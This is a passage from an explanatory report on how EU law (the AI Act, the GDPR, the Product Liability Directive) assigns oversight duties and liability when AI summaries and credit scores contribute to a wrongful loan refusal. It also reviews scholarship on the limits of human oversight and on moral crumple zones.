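The bank must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These probably don't include the language-model company's record of which version wrote the summary. Six months may also be too short for an applicant who discovers the mistake the following year, when a second bank refuses her. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial-services law requires, and they satisfy the general duty to monitor the system by following that law's rules on internal governance. How well the bank monitors the summaries therefore depends partly on rules outside the AI Act.

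### What component suppliers owe

The vendor can't explain the summary model's weaknesses to the bank unless the model's developer explains them to the vendor. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For example, the agreement might require the developer to warn the vendor before replacing the model, report known problems with reading tables, and allow tests on sample bank statements. The Act leaves such details to the parties, though the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

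Suppliers of free, open-source tools don't need an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), an amendment from summer 2026, added breaches of the supplier rule to the offences that can lead to fines. The maximum fine for these offences is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

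CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act suggest. If the vendor buys the language model through a gateway, the vendor needs an agreement with the gateway, which can pass on only what its own contract with the model company allows it to obtain. The bank is not a party to the vendor's agreement with its suppliers, so this rule gives the bank no right to see their traces.

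The bank also takes on a provider's duties if its staff build their own summary tool from a general-purpose chatbot, because this changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's developer must then give the bank technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

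However, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to avoid responsibility. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its documents present it as broadly usable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the documents doesn't help if the marketing promotes them. Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the rules, which could reach ordinary chatbots and agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

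### When the AI Act's duties apply

These high-risk duties do not apply to a loan refused in 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

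Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's explanation in the Omnibus, placing one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a vendor lawfully sells its software to a single bank in November 2027, it can sell the same design to other banks in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

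Vendors often replace the models inside compound systems, but the explanation refers to a significant change in "the design" and doesn't mention replaced models. If replacing the language model counts as such a change, the vendor could lose its exemption as soon as the model's developer retires the old version. If it doesn't, the software could keep producing summaries with a series of new models that never had to meet the Act's requirements as part of this system.

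There is still little official guidance on Article 14. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties in Articles 25 and 26, but the May draft covers only classification and leaves those subjects to later documents. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*, but it refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024.

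### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR already applies to the refused loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the applicant can still demand that a human intervene, give her view and contest the result.

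The bank might say that Article 22 is irrelevant because an employee made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A woman identified as OQ had been refused a loan after a lender received negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain its data and delete incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

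The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

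Article 22 therefore still covers the agency even if the bank has a nominal human checkpoint. The bank's refusal may also count as fully automated if an employee merely passes on the score. Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. As with the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, a high refusal rate alone can't show whether employees follow the score blindly. A bank could test this by giving employees old files with the score changed at random and nothing else altered. If they refused 90% of the files with a low score and 15% of those with a high score, their decision would depend on the score in at least three-quarters of cases.

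The ruling applies less clearly when several models contribute. SCHUFA's score was a single number about a person's ability to pay, whereas the employee in the example also read a summary. If the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 50, the score of 41 decided the outcome and the wrong car loan made no difference. If the employee would normally approve someone with that score, the car loan may have led to the refusal. The employee may also have relied moderately on each output and would have approved the loan if either had been better. The bank could then argue that it didn't draw strongly on any one output. That argument would probably face resistance because it would recreate the gap that the Court wanted to close, but the judgment doesn't address it.

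A second ruling, in February 2025 (case C-203/22), made explanations more useful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court decided that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

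In the loan example, an explanation of the score alone would not reveal the error, which is in the summary. The applicant could ask the bank for the personal data it holds about her, including the summary, and have the record of her car loan corrected. This gives her a better chance of getting the error fixed than the employee's first review did, because she knows she paid off the loan and can prove it with the lender's letter.

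In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would give banks more freedom to automate refusals, but applicants could still demand human intervention. The proposal was in a separate package from the Omnibus of July 2026, which didn't amend the GDPR.

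### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces a product liability law from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or as an online service. It excludes free, open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't need to prove negligence.

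The loan applicant would probably get no compensation under this directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for liability. If she takes out a more expensive loan elsewhere, the extra interest is a purely financial loss.

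She may have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial and non-financial harm. She would have to show that someone breached the GDPR, perhaps by using inaccurate data about her, and that the breach harmed her. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

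The new directive fits the medical cases better. Suppose a clinic's drafting tool writes a message that wrongly tells a patient to keep taking two medicines that are dangerous together, a physician approves it, and the patient is injured. If the tool was defective, the physician's approval does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because the directive forbids reducing the manufacturer's liability when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the injury. The manufacturer may still be able to recover part of the money from the physician or clinic under national law.

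The company that made the language model may also be liable, because the directive covers makers of defective components, including software. The patient can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. The model company has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished tool or from the tool maker's instructions. For example, if the tool maker had removed the patient's list of medicines from the model's input, the model company could argue that its component worked properly.

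The tool maker might argue that wrong advice is not a defective product. In case C-65/20 (2021), the Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a column in it told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Under the new directive's recitals, too, information is not a product. But a drafting tool is software meant to write safe messages, so the comparison with a newspaper is weak, though courts will have to settle the point.

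Rules on disclosing evidence and presuming defects help patients who can't inspect the system. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The recitals give missing logging functions as an example, so the AI Act's logging rule helps injured people more than it would alone.

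A court must presume that an especially complex product was defective, that its defect caused the harm, or both, if the claimant shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure. The patient wouldn't have to identify the faulty step, which even experts struggle to do, as the attempts to trace errors automatically showed. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

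The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the old law continues to govern earlier ones. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. States have little freedom to change the main rules, but if one misses the deadline, a patient there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Until the state acts, its courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

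### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives reason to doubt that the employee protects the loan applicant. Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two connected problems. First, research shows that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and they follow bad advice and sometimes overrule good advice. Second, the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

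The catch rates in the earlier sections support the first point for permission prompts and drafted messages. If bank employees caught one in seven summary errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, a summary tool that made errors in 5% of files would still leave errors in about 4.3%. The bank could still advertise that a person reviews every decision.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Providers also have duties on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 treats oversight as especially relevant to the risks that remain after those measures. Kenya's clinics also show that people and models can correct each other when their work is suitably arranged. But this defense holds only if regulators ask for evidence that a particular check works. If they accept a training certificate and an override button as proof, Green's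 criticism also applies to the Act.

Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification before the agency uses the system. A private bank has no electorate, so this second step would need a substitute, such as approval by a financial regulator. The first step transfers easily. Before using the software for real applicants, the bank could publish how often its employees catch planted errors.

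A person can also help in ways that a catch rate doesn't measure. The applicant can explain her circumstances to an employee and ask for an exception. That is a reason to have a good appeals process more than a reason to have an employee glance at every file.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An employee becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

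One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious errors in response. Much of the public account focused on those errors, but the design of the system had made them more likely. Elish emphasised that automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand, then suddenly returned control to them in confusing conditions.

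The loan employee is in a similar position, with less at stake. The bank chose the software, the vendor decided what appeared on the screen, and a manager set the number of files per hour. If the applicant complains, the log shows the employee's name next to "Refuse". In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026) describe a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over when one of them gives a response that is on a list of warning signs. They consider the therapist responsible but "disempowered", since she can intervene only after the software alerts her.

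European law partly addresses Elish's concern, because it puts the main duties on organisations. The AI Act imposes them on the vendor and the bank, the GDPR on the companies that control or process the data, and the Product Liability Directive on manufacturers. Businesses also paid in the disputes over the court brief, the consultancy report and the airline chatbot. None of this stops the bank from disciplining the employee. She could argue that the bank had failed to give her the authority and support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires, which would be easier to prove if the records showed how long she had for each file and what she could see.

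Elish's argument can also excuse too much. A lawyer who signs a brief without looking up its cases has the power and the time to check them. It would be fairer to judge people by what they could realistically have done. If the loan employee had ten minutes and a link to the March statement, she deserves some of the blame. If she had forty seconds and only the summary, nearly all the blame belongs to the people who designed her job.

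### Accountability along the supply chain

Percy and d'Avila Garcez want to organise accountability around the whole supply chain rather than the team that builds the final application. They draw on *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), in which Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued that responsibility is hard to assign when several companies produce a result together and each can see only a short distance along the chain. Under the newer proposal, model developers, application developers and users would each answer for their own contribution. Independent auditors would test the claims one company makes to the next, and contracts would allow customers to rely on those claims. Everyone would also monitor results after launch, because many failures appear only in use.

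For the loan, the language-model company would document how often its model misreads bank statements. The vendor would test the complete software, and the credit agency would publish evidence that its scores are accurate. The bank would analyse its appeals. If 30 applicants a month successfully complained about debts they had already paid, it would notice a pattern that no employee could see in a single file. It would report the pattern to the vendor, which could use its traces to find the faulty summaries and warn its other customers.

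Percy and d'Avila Garcez test the idea only on a hypothetical security system, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces errors. They acknowledge that it needs credible evaluations, shared information and suitable incentives, without which voluntary arrangements could become mere formalities or be controlled by dominant companies. A small vendor has little power to demand failure records from a large model company. The AI Act strengthens the vendor's position somewhat by making an agreement compulsory, but this requirement doesn't settle what the contract must contain.

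Their claim that assurance can pass from one layer to the next through certificates and contracts has a more basic problem. As Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot illustrated, every component can pass its own test while the combination fails. An accurate summary and an accurate score could still mislead an employee if both reflected the same old debt and she counted it twice. Someone has to test the whole system and take responsibility for it, and the AI Act gives most of that job to the provider.

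Dividing responsibility also shouldn't force the applicant to find out which company made the mistake. Under the Product Liability Directive, the injured patient can claim full compensation from one liable company. The GDPR has a similar rule when several companies are responsible for the same unlawful use of data. If the bank had to compensate the loan applicant in full, it would have a reason to demand better records from the vendor, which would then have a reason to demand them from the language-model company.
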